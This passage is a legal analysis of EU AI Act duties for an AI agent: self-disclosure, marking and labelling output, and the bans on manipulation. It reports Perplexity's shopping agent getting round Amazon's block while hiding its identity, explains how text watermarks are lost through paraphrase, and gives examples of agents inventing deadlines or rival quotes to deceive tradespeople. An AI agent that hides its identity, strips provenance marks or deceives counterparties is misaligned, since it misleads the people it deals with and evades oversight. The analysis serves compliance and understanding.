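The European Commission lists identifiers and credentials among its examples of how an agent can disclose itself, "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". In a footnote, it suggests that both kinds of wallet could hold attestations of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations, for "seamless and trustworthy disclosure" to people. This is an example, not a requirement, and a credential can't replace a notice that people can read or hear.

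"Seamless" is optimistic, because a plumber who reads the agent's e-mail can't check an attestation unless the mail program does it and displays the result. The Commission also doesn't say who would issue an attestation for an agent, or how often the issuer would have to renew it when the maker changes the model. Business Wallets would suit Elmhurst best, but they are the option furthest from existing.

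Credentials are more immediately useful between machines. The plumbing company's booking agent could check Elmhurst's statement in a fraction of a second and refuse an order above €1,000. If it passed the job to a subcontractor's agent, it could attach the statement and add its own, so that the last company in the chain could see who had authorised each step. Nannini and colleagues identify transparency across such chains as a compliance challenge specific to agents. The statements would help only if every agent in the chain kept them, and the plumber who does the job would still need a sentence in plain language.

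In the meantime, the easiest check is for the plumber to call Elmhurst's office and confirm the order, using the number on Elmhurst's own website rather than one in the message. The notice can include this suggestion. The same check works when the agent contacts the plumber by phone, where it usually has no way to present a credential.

### Websites that block agents

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser contains an agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products on Amazon.com when a customer asks. In the appeal court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) writes that Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an agent was active is "at the core of the dispute". Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

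According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get round the block. Amazon sued in November under US federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked.

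A district court ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store, but the appeal court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The appeal court therefore concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking laws. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let this ruling stand on 10 September.

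Smith limited the ruling on Perplexity's AI shopping agent to the evidence in the case, left open whether an AI company might control an agent closely enough to be responsible for its access, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling is therefore narrower than Rijo's (2026) claim in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

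Amazon has since turned to those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. One of Amazon's objections is that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. There appears to have been no later ruling in the Perplexity case by early December.

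The case concerns US law, and the AI Act would treat the same behaviour differently. Article 50(1) doesn't stop an agent from posing as a Chrome browser to load a price list, but it applies once the agent writes to a seller. An agent could therefore comply by identifying itself to the seller, even if it hid from the website during the same visit. The website would soon detect the agent if it scanned the agent's messages.

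Amazon argues that apps which buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision on whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant", so a website's instructions to automated crawlers shouldn't bind it. Amazon is right about openness, because a shop that can't tell agents from people can't slow down a faulty agent or work out who placed a strange order. Its case for refusing agents altogether is weaker, since the appeal court found little evidence that the Assistant harmed Amazon's customers or security, and Amazon has a commercial interest in promoting its own agents.

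Websites can block declared agents with a simple rule, but finding undeclared ones takes real effort. If websites refuse every declared agent, only undeclared ones will get in, which creates an incentive not to declare. Websites could reduce this incentive by giving declared agents limited access. For instance, a shop might let an agent with a valid signature read prices and fill a basket, but have the customer confirm the purchase. Large companies could agree on such terms directly, as travel agencies and airlines do. Lawmakers could also forbid websites to refuse an agent merely because it identifies itself, but the AI Act contains no such rule, and many shops would object to serving software they don't trust.

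The software firm should have its agent identify itself to websites even where the AI Act doesn't require this. When a supplier's website refuses the agent, the agent can tell the manager and offer to phone or e-mail the supplier instead. This is less convenient for the manager, but an agent that enters a site without identifying itself may put its user in breach of contract. Amazon's message to Muse users, for example, cited terms that its customers had accepted.

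### The privacy cost of naming the principal

A company's name is normally public and isn't personal data, but naming a private person can reveal sensitive information about them. If a tenant asks an agent to find a fertility clinic with an available appointment, and the agent names the tenant when it writes to six clinics, all six learn that the tenant is looking for fertility treatment, and five have no further use for that information. A permanent identifier for each customer would create a similar problem on the web, because websites could use it to link that customer's visits. A signature that identifies only the product, as ChatGPT Agent's does, avoids this but doesn't show whom the agent is acting for.

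The European Commission notes that Article 50(1) leaves data protection law unaffected, but it doesn't discuss the privacy a private principal loses by being named. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, organisations may process only the personal data that their purpose requires. The AI Act's text gives little support for a duty to name the principal, so a provider would find it hard to argue that the Act obliges it to reveal the tenant's name to all six clinics.

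One answer is to disclose in stages. In its first message, the agent uses the "private client" wording and asks about appointments. It gives the tenant's name only to the clinic that the tenant chooses, when the clinic needs it for the booking. A separate reply address for each enquiry lets each clinic respond without being able to link the enquiry to the tenant's other messages.

Digital Identity Wallets could make this more trustworthy, because Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires them to let people reveal selected facts about themselves and use pseudonyms. The tenant's agent might then prove that it acts for a real adult who lives in the city, without giving a name. The clinic could be more confident that the enquiry wasn't a hoax, and the tenant would have disclosed only what the clinic needed at that point.

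A customer's anonymity is harder to justify once the other party has to spend money. A plumber asked to drive across town needs to know who will pay, and proof that the customer is an adult doesn't help if nobody is home. The agent could offer a deposit, or name the customer when the plumber accepts the job. If something goes wrong before then, the software firm may be the only one able to link the enquiry to a customer. To do so, it would need to keep a record containing sensitive personal data.

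## Marking and labelling what an agent produces

A disclosure informs the people an agent is dealing with, but the text or recordings the agent produces may also reach others. A tenant can forward the agent's letter to a lawyer, and a local newspaper can copy an article from the property manager's website. The duties to mark and to label therefore apply to the content itself. The duty to mark falls on the software firm under Article 50(2), and the duty to label falls on the property manager under Article 50(4).

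### Which outputs need a mark

Article 50(2) covers text, images, audio and video. Under paragraph 63 of the European Commission's Transparency Guidelines, it covers an agent's action only if the action results in AI-generated content that people can perceive. The guidelines exclude reasoning steps and any action that "is not intended to be directly perceived by natural persons", such as a web request or a click in a browser.

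The table applies this rule and the main exceptions to the property manager's agent.

| Output | Mark needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail asking a plumber for a quote | Yes | A person reads the text |
| The agent's reasoning about whom to call | No | Intermediate step |
| Clicks through a supplier's catalogue | No | Browser action |
| A script that sorts invoices, with its comments | No | Source code |
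| Request to a plumbing company's booking agent | No, if no person sees it | Exchange between machines |
| "Boiler, flat 12" in a calendar | No | Very short output |
| Three quotes sorted by price | No | Arranges existing content |
| Three quotes summarised in a paragraph | Yes | A summary is new content |
| The manager's own letter with the spelling corrected | No | Standard editing |
| The same letter translated into Polish | No | The meaning stays the same |
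| The manager's notes turned into a letter | Yes | Style and structure change |
| A spoken message on a plumber's voicemail | Yes | Synthetic audio |

Many borderline cases will involve the editing exceptions. Standard editing prepares existing content for publication, for instance by correcting grammar or layout. Changes that affect meaning, style or intent fall outside it. If the manager types "hot water off till fri, sorry" and the agent turns this into three polite paragraphs, the agent has gone beyond standard editing and written a letter. The exemption for translations is more surprising, since the machine generates every word of the result.

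Another exemption, for business applications, covers strictly technical output, such as internal maintenance records, that only a defined group of staff will see and that safeguards keep inside the company. It excludes consumer-facing systems, so it may not apply to the office agent, which writes to tenants. Marking the agent's maintenance log would be easier than arguing that the exemption covers it.

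Live phone calls are harder to classify. The Commission may exempt content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking it isn't technically feasible and listeners know it comes from an AI. A call that begins with a proper disclosure could qualify, but the provider can't rely on the exemption for every call because it doesn't know whether the recipient's phone system records them.

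### Text typed into a web form

Suppose a plumbing company takes requests only through its website. The agent picks "heating" from a menu, enters a postcode, describes the fault in four sentences and submits the form. Paragraph 63 exempts all of these steps as browser actions, but a clerk will read the description.

The exemption should cover the agent's clicks but not the description it writes. Under paragraph 63, the test is whether people are meant to perceive the output directly, and text entered in a box labelled "Describe your problem" is meant to be read. Exempting the description would also make Article 50(2) very easy to avoid. An agent that uses webmail sends its e-mails through browser actions too, so if the exemption were read literally, it would never have to mark them.

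The exemption for exchanges between machines covers only output intended "exclusively" for machines. A provider that can't tell whether a person or a program will process the form can hardly claim that its output meets this condition. It is sensible to follow the Commission's approach to disclosure and assume a human reader wherever one is reasonably likely.

The answer changes little in practice here, because four sentences are too short to mark reliably. It matters more when the agent submits a two-page objection to a planning application through a council's online form.

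### Marking, detection and the four quality tests

Article 50(2) also requires providers to make their output detectable, because a mark is useless if nobody can read it. The European Commission treats marking and detection as separate duties, and a provider must do both to comply. People who may see the content need access to a detector whose result they can understand.

However, someone has to decide to use the detector. The Commission interprets "first exposure" here as the moment when a person wants to check where something came from. A plumber who doesn't think to check will therefore learn nothing from a mark. Marks are more useful to online platforms, journalists and authorities, who may check large amounts of content.

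The technical solution must pass four tests:

- **Effective:** it finds the provider's marks and enables people to recognise the content as AI-generated.
- **Reliable:** it accurately distinguishes the system's output from other content under normal conditions.
- **Robust:** it still does so after common alterations, such as compression or paraphrase, and after deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems.

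The provider can combine techniques so that one makes up for another's weakness. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), or the Transparency Code, sets out which combinations signatories should use. The code is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the Commission.

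| Content | Marks under the Transparency Code | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark | The public, if it may see the content |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata, and a watermark unless the text is very short | The public, if it may see the content |
| Free-form text of at least 200 tokens, such as a long chat reply | A watermark | Possibly only verified experts for now |
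| Free-form text under 200 tokens | None | Nobody |

Two hundred tokens (words or parts of words) are about 150 English words, and many requests for a quote are shorter. Article 50(2) still covers them because they are much longer than the single words and captions that the Guidelines exclude, but the Transparency Code does not require them to carry a watermark.

The code doesn't mention e-mail. An HTML e-mail resembles text in a file, which can carry metadata, while a plain-text e-mail is more like a chat reply. Even a plain-text e-mail has header lines that readers rarely see, so the firm's gateway could add a signed statement there. The gateway could also log the agent's messages to confirm that the agent wrote a particular one. The code permits logging only in addition to marks, and it limits how long the provider can keep the content.

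The code sets no minimum score for reliability or robustness. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates", but until recognised benchmarks exist, they test against their own benchmarks, subject to review by the authorities. This is understandable while the technology is changing, but it means two firms with very different error rates could both claim to comply.

Interoperability is the least developed of the four. An agent might generate text with one company's model, speech with another's and images with a third's, so a recipient would have three detectors to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signal in the content that points to the right detector. Some companies are already cooperating. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners.

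### How metadata and watermarks work

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The software that creates the file calculates a hash, which is a short code derived from the file's contents, and writes a statement that an AI system made the file. It then signs both, much as an agent can sign its web requests. A detector can show whether anyone has changed the file, but not whether someone has deleted the whole record.

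The best-known standard for provenance records is C2PA, which companies also call Content Credentials. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, interprets the code's call for richer provenance information as a reference to C2PA and a related standard.

The code encourages providers to include the name of the AI system, the provider and the time in their marks. Under the Guidelines, however, marks shouldn't include information about the person who created the content. The mark in a letter to tenants can therefore identify the office agent but shouldn't name the employee who asked for the letter. The agent's disclosure to a plumber, by contrast, should name the company it acts for.

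Plain text has nowhere to attach a record, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations* describes a secret key that influences the choice when several continuations would be equally natural. A common published method, the "green list", works as follows:

1. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is.
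2. A secret key divides the vocabulary into green tokens and the rest, usually in a new way at each step.
3. The software makes the green tokens slightly more likely, and the model chooses its next token.
4. A detector that has the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens in the finished text.

If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens written without the watermark should contain about γT green ones. The detector compares this with the number it finds, G:

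z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A high z means that the text is unlikely to contain so many green tokens by chance. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses a γ of 0.25 in its main tests. Suppose the watermark raises the green share from 25% to 40%. A text of 200 tokens then has 80 green ones instead of 50, and z is about 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance. A text of 50 tokens has 20 instead of 12.5, and z is only about 2.4. Roughly one unmarked text in a hundred would score that high, which is far too many false alarms for a mail service that checks thousands of messages a day.

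Paraphrasing has the same effect as shortening. Replacing half the words in the longer text lowers its green share to about 32.5%, which also brings z down to 2.4.

Anthropic hasn't published its algorithm, so its figures may differ, but any watermark based on word choice needs enough words and some freedom in choosing them. An agent that orders a pump has to give the right address, part number and price, so it can't change "€480" to suit the watermark.

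### What survives copying, editing and conversion

The two kinds of mark fail in different circumstances, which is the main reason for combining them.

| What happens to the content | Watermark in the words | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies and pastes the text | Usually survives | Lost |
| Someone edits it lightly | Weaker, but may survive | No longer matches the file |
| Someone paraphrases it heavily | Often lost | Lost if the new text is in a new file |
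| Someone converts or re-saves the file | Survives if the words stay the same | May be lost |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Survives if software reads the words back correctly | Lost |

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge limits to their watermarks. Claude's may survive copying, pasting and some editing, but extensive changes make it harder to detect, according to Waters (2026), in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company's own tests show that editing can weaken the mark, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. Anthropic also lists screenshots, format conversion and re-saving as ways to lose file metadata, according to *Claude AI Watermark Explained*, a blog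 post by the vendor Ampere.sh.

*SAMark* (2026) grades text watermarking methods by the share of marked texts they still detect after a model has paraphrased whole paragraphs, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The top grade starts at 70%, so a method can earn it while missing three in ten paraphrased texts. Methods that detect fewer than 30% get the bottom grade.

Newer techniques may do better. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a way to mark text by steering the model's internal activity instead of favouring a list of words, as a green-list watermark does. In tests on news and explanatory answers, the new mark survived better than a green-list watermark when the text was rewritten by DIPPER-XXL, a program that paraphrases several sentences at once. Its accuracy fell slightly when the human-written texts were paraphrased too, because paraphrasing could make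 them look marked. For someone accused of passing off AI text as their own, such a false positive is worse than a missed detection.

*Stability-Aware Feature Design* tests detection on books, news articles and encyclopaedia entries that a model has rewritten up to eight times in a row. Repeated rewriting can also happen when agents work in chains. For example, one agent drafts a report, another shortens it, and the recipient's mail program summarises it. If each uses a different model, the last model's watermark may be the only one left.

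An agent can also remove its own marks by accident. It might generate a picture with valid metadata, then lose that metadata when it uses an ordinary tool to shrink the picture for the website. Signatories of the Transparency Code must try to preserve existing metadata when their system transforms content. The firm should therefore check for marks at the gateway, after all the processing, just as it checks for the disclosure notice.

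### What "technically feasible" demands

A provider has to meet the four quality tests only "as far as this is technically feasible". Under the European Commission's interpretation, feasibility depends on whether currently available technology can meet the tests within the system's architecture, not on the provider's own resources. The provider needn't use a method that isn't yet on the market, and "state of the art" means accepted good practice, not the latest experimental methods. The cost of implementation can also count, particularly where the output is unlikely to deceive anyone.

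The software firm has to mark files and longer texts, because it can already buy models that do this. It doesn't have to adopt a method from a research paper or guarantee that a mark will survive a complete rewrite, but it must keep up with accepted practice as it improves.

How much work this involves depends on the model company. Anthropic marks output from supported models in its own products and through its programming interface, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. CyberInsider's *Anthropic adds invisible watermarks to Claude-generated text* reports that the text watermark also applies through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI marks ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, but developers who build on its models have to switch marking on themselves. A firm that overlooks this setting could be selling an agent that breaks Article 50(2). Older models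 also need checking, since the transition period ended on 2 December and Anthropic describes its support for them as still in progress.

If a model doesn't watermark its text, another model can rewrite the finished text and add a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that this works well on open-ended text such as books and encyclopaedia articles, but less well on computer code, where the rewriter has little freedom because the code must still run. Business e-mails probably fall in between. Rewriting can also introduce errors, and adding a watermark doesn't justify an error such as sending a plumber to the wrong flat.

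When competing models support marking, the firm has a weak argument that marking isn't feasible within its own architecture because its model company doesn't offer it. The firm chose that architecture. A property manager who runs an open-weight model has an even weaker argument, because anyone who runs the model controls how it selects each token and can add a watermark at that point with free toolkits such as MarkLLM.

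Some providers mark more than the law requires. Stan (2026) explains in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a watermark inside the model marks its output whether it writes a full draft or corrects a comma, so Claude also marks text that it has only proofread or translated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by people could get an AI signature this way.

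The Act doesn't forbid extra marks, but they make detection results easier to misread. Anthropic says a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. If the manager wrote a letter and the agent corrected its spelling, a positive result would be accurate in that sense but would mislead most people who saw it.

For now, few people will see such results. Anthropic offers detection only to eligible organisations, and OpenAI is starting with researchers. The Transparency Code allows providers to restrict access to detection for free-form text until detectors improve, because unreliable results could mislead the public. The restriction is reasonable, but it means the plumber cannot check a suspicious e-mail for a watermark.

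### Deep fakes: a photograph and a voice

The property manager, as deployer, must label deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The duty applies even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to improve the photographs of a flat to let. Brightening a dark kitchen is normally a minor adjustment. Removing a damp stain from the bedroom wall gives people a false impression of the flat, so the result is probably a deep fake and needs a label. Even with the label, the advertisement would break consumer law if it still misled tenants.

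The agent's voice may be a deep fake too. The Commission interprets "existing" in the Act's definition to include people who could plausibly exist, and "persons" to include realistic AI personas and their voices. Under this reading, if an agent phones a plumber as "Anna" in a natural-sounding voice, that voice could be a deep fake even though it imitates nobody. The Act's wording gives this reading limited support, because an invented voice doesn't resemble an existing person in the ordinary sense.

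If the courts accept the broad reading, a manager who suppresses the agent's disclosure would breach Article 50(4) by leaving a realistic voice unlabelled. This would partly close the gap that Article 50(1) leaves in such cases, but only for calls, because text can't be a deep fake. If the agent says at the start of the call that it is an AI, the same sentence can serve as the label.

The European Commission offers a free icon for labelling images. It shows the letters "AI", and two versions add the word "generated" or "modified". In the Commission's user tests, the versions with a word were clearer and easier to notice. Under the Transparency Code, the label must be visible without a click. The code also encourages providers to build in a labelling option. An agent that posts photographs by itself needs this option because nobody at the company is there to add the icon.

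### The tenants' letter and the heating-rules article

Article 50(4) also covers text, but only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission considers a text published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence and messages to a closed group don't count, even in a professional context.

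The letter about the hot water therefore needs no label under Article 50(4), because it goes to a list of named tenants and a private landlord's broken boiler is not really a subject for public debate. The software firm still has to mark the text if the agent wrote it, and the agent must identify itself as an AI if it corresponds with the tenants directly. If the manager posted the letter on the public website, it would count as published but would probably still not need a label. A warning about dangerous bacteria in the water might need one, since public health is on the Commission's list of public-interest matters.

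The article on local heating rules is much more likely to need a label. Anyone can read it on Elmhurst Lettings' website, it sets out facts, and it concerns public regulation and perhaps environmental protection or consumer safety. The subject only needs to matter locally. Elmhurst can't avoid the labelling duty by calling the article marketing, although a page that merely advertised its flats wouldn't normally need a label.

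Under the Transparency Code, the label should be in a clear place near the beginning, such as next to the headline. If the agent wrote only part of the article, Elmhurst can label only that part where appropriate.

### When human review replaces the label

Elmhurst can publish the article without a label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

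Human review means someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. A spelling check, a written policy or a quick click on "approve" isn't enough.

An agent that publishes unattended can't meet the first condition, because nobody has examined the article. Elmhurst is legally responsible for its website, but the exception requires both conditions. The Act is clear on this point, but the Transparency Code is confusing. It defines the text that needs a label as text without human review "and" without anyone holding editorial responsibility. Read literally, that would exempt Elmhurst if it merely accepted responsibility, but a voluntary code can't change the Act.

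Review by another AI system doesn't count either. One of the Commission's examples of insufficient review is a website where a second AI system reviews and edits the articles and a human editor checks only the grammar. The exception requires a person to have examined the text and someone to take responsibility for it, even if a good model might find more factual errors than a tired property manager. Elmhurst can still use a second model to find doubtful claims, as long as a person then assesses the article's substance.

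A better objection is that human review doesn't change who wrote the article. The Transparency Code describes the label as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, yet the exception removes the label for a reason more to do with trustworthiness. Stan notes that an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label if a named human approves it. Lawmakers seem to have decided that readers need a warning mainly when nobody has checked the text. That choice is defensible, but it means readers can infer very little about who wrote a text from the absence of a label.

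Under paragraph 136 of the Guidelines, the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after a reviewer approves the text. This is a particular risk with agents, because a manager may ask one to keep the website up to date. Suppose somebody approves an article in January, and in March the agent changes the deadline it gives for replacing old boilers. The article then needs either a new review or a label, though correcting a comma shouldn't require either.

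The Commission exempts translation from marking, but it also lists AI-supported translation as an example of text that qualifies for the human-review exception once someone has reviewed it. This suggests that an unreviewed translation could need a label even though it needs no mark. If the agent adds a Polish version of the heating article after sign-off, Elmhurst should either have a Polish reader check it or label it.

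### An approval step before publication

The software firm can build the following procedure into the agent, so that its customers don't have to invent one:

1. **The agent can only save drafts.** It has no password or other means of publishing to the website itself.
2. **It sends the draft to a suitable reviewer.** For the heating article, this might be Elmhurst's building manager, who knows the local rules. The agent lists each factual claim with a link to its source.
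3. **The reviewer checks the substance.** They open the sources, correct mistakes and decide whether the article is fit to publish. They can reject it, and the screen has no button for approving several drafts at once.
4. **Approval locks the text.** The system calculates a hash of the approved version, and the website accepts only a version with the same hash. Even a corrected comma sends the article back, which is stricter than the law but much easier to automate than judging which changes are substantive.
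5. **The website names who is responsible.** Elmhurst accepts editorial responsibility and publishes its contact details where readers can easily find them. If it has signed the Transparency Code, it also keeps a short description of its review process and the people assigned to it.
6. **Without approval, nothing goes out unlabelled.** If the building manager is on holiday, the article waits, or the system publishes it with the "AI generated" icon next to the headline.

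## Preventing manipulation and exploitation

A message can include every notice and mark the AI Act requires and still push its reader into a seriously harmful decision. Article 5(1)(a) therefore bans harmful manipulation and deception by AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Both bans apply to general-purpose and narrow systems, and the European Commission identifies them as particularly relevant to agents.

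The most detailed guide to both is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The final version, C(2025) 5052, has been available in all official languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Like the Transparency Guidelines, the text is non-binding, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) confirms. There is little other guidance. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal analyses, found that no authority had announced any action under them.

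### The elements of each ban

Each ban applies only if all its conditions are met at once.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
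| Harm | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely |
| Who may suffer it | The person influenced, another person or a group | The person influenced or another person |

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for example by showing images too briefly to notice. They matter less for an agent that mainly writes text and makes phone calls. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The prohibition also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm.

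The European Commission borrows the test for distorted behaviour from consumer law. An authority has to prove only that the technique was likely to change someone's decision, not that it did. It normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would react, but it can look at one individual if the manipulation is personalised. Looking at the individual suits agents, which can write each message for a single recipient.

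Article 5(1)(a) applies "reasonably likely" to the harm and not to the decision, which could suggest that a system must already have changed someone's decision before the ban applies. But the Act also bans putting a manipulative system on the market, and that ban would be pointless if authorities had to wait until the system had manipulated someone.

Article 5(1)(b) also covers only some kinds of vulnerability. A "specific" economic situation can be temporary, such as unemployment or heavy debt, so a tenant who can't pay the rent may well be protected. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). A system that disadvantages poor people through accidental bias isn't automatically exploiting them, unless the provider knows about unlawful discrimination and likely significant harm and does nothing.

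### Manipulation that nobody planned

Recital 29, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, states that the provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm, although the phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests that a person must have planned the manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) also covers systems that only have the "effect" of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that lawmakers added this during the negotiations, since the original proposal covered only systems meant to distort behaviour.

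The European Commission also applies the ban to systems that learn to manipulate people without being designed to. They can learn this from training data that contain many examples of manipulation, or because the people who train them give manipulative responses better ratings. If the software firm trained its office agent to get the lowest possible price, the agent might learn to give plumbers false deadlines because doing so lowers their quotes.

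The ban doesn't cover manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. A system that occasionally makes up facts may also fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

This reading somewhat stretches the word "purposefully", because it lets the purpose belong to the system instead of a person. The Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, and a court could use that principle to require a human purpose. But a provider would then be safest if it never looked at what its agent had learned, which can't be what lawmakers wanted. The argument for requiring a human purpose is also weaker for deception, since "purposefully" may qualify only "manipulative".

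### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as transparent, based on accurate and relevant information, and leaving people free to decide. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and personalised recommendations can qualify as lawful persuasion if people understand and control them. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and raises the price when they are most likely to buy is manipulative.

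The description is rather idealised. It includes explaining the system's objectives and serving both sides' interests, and people haggling over a price almost never do either. The property manager's agent doesn't have to tell a plumber the highest price it would pay. A system that falls short of the description is banned only if it also meets the other conditions for a ban.

Disclosure doesn't make manipulation lawful. The Commission says that notices and labels reduce the risk of deception, but that a deceptive technique may distort behaviour despite them. For example, a plumber who knows that a caller is an AI can still be deceived if it invents a quote from a rival. Article 5(1)(a) also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but can't resist it.

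An agent that fails to identify itself doesn't automatically breach Article 5. The missing notice can be part of a deception, but a breach also requires that the deception distort someone's decision in a significantly harmful way.

### Harm that builds up over many steps

Over weeks of contact, an agent can manipulate a person through a series of messages, none of which would worry a reviewer on its own. Suppose an insurance company's agent writes to an 82-year-old widower. On Monday it asks about his house, on Wednesday it sends accurate burglary figures for his street, and on Friday it mentions that he lives alone. The following week it offers him a policy at three times the usual price. The sequence is manipulative if the agent chose these messages because fear would make him more likely to buy.

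The AI Act can cover manipulation through a series of harmless messages, although it doesn't do so explicitly. The natural reading of Article 5 is that such messages can together form one prohibited technique, because the article concerns a system's effect on someone's behaviour and never mentions individual messages. The European Commission doesn't quite say this, but it counts "the cumulative effects of multiple actions" when it assesses how serious a harm is. It also recognises that psychological harm can accumulate unnoticed and that several techniques can have a combined impact.

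Advice can escalate in a similar way. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that is meant to encourage exercise but pushes some users to train without rest or water. If a heart attack is foreseeable and the provider has taken no suitable precautions, the ban applies whatever the provider intended.

Emotional dependence separates prohibited companion agents from lawful ones. A warm, human-like companion is lawful even if it holds people's attention, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The Commission describes a prohibited companion as one that makes users dependent and encourages behaviour resembling addiction. A single conversation would rarely show which kind an agent is.

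### Harm to outside persons

On paper, Article 5 protects other people as fully as it protects users. It refers to "a person", not a user or customer, so it covers a plumber dealing with a manager's agent. It can also apply when the agent manipulates one person and another suffers, such as when it misleads the manager into leaving a dangerous boiler on. Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploitation, doesn't mention harm to groups, but the European Commission interprets it consistently with the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) and considers harm to other people under both.

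This protection goes beyond consumer law, which doesn't help a plumber who acts as a business. But it doesn't apply if the office agent deceives a plumbing company's booking agent and no human makes a decision, because no person's behaviour has been distorted. This is true even if the company loses a lot of money.

In practice, the software firm also finds it harder to protect people who are not its customers. It can ask customers how old they are or whether they understand a transaction, but it knows almost nothing about a stranger whom the agent phones once. The stranger has no account, settings or earlier conversations to compare with that call.

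### Small losses for many people

Suppose an agent used across Europe invents rival quotes to get 5,000 tradespeople to lower their prices by €40 each. Each tradesperson loses a small amount, but together they lose €200,000.

Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", which supports adding up individual losses. The European Commission considers it relevant whether a harm affects many people, but states that the individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case". On that view, the number of people affected can matter only when each person's loss is already serious, so 5,000 trivial losses can't add up to a prohibited practice.

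The Act's wording would allow a court to disagree, though the principle of narrow interpretation makes this unlikely. Consumer law can deal with small losses to consumers because it has no threshold of significant harm, but the tradespeople can't rely on it. Harm spread thinly across small businesses is therefore the clearest gap in the bans, and agents could exploit it with little effort. Repeated small harms to the same person may still be covered, because the Commission accepts that even short-lived effects can become significant if they occur often.

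### What the AI Omnibus added

The AI Omnibus left both bans unchanged and added two others. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

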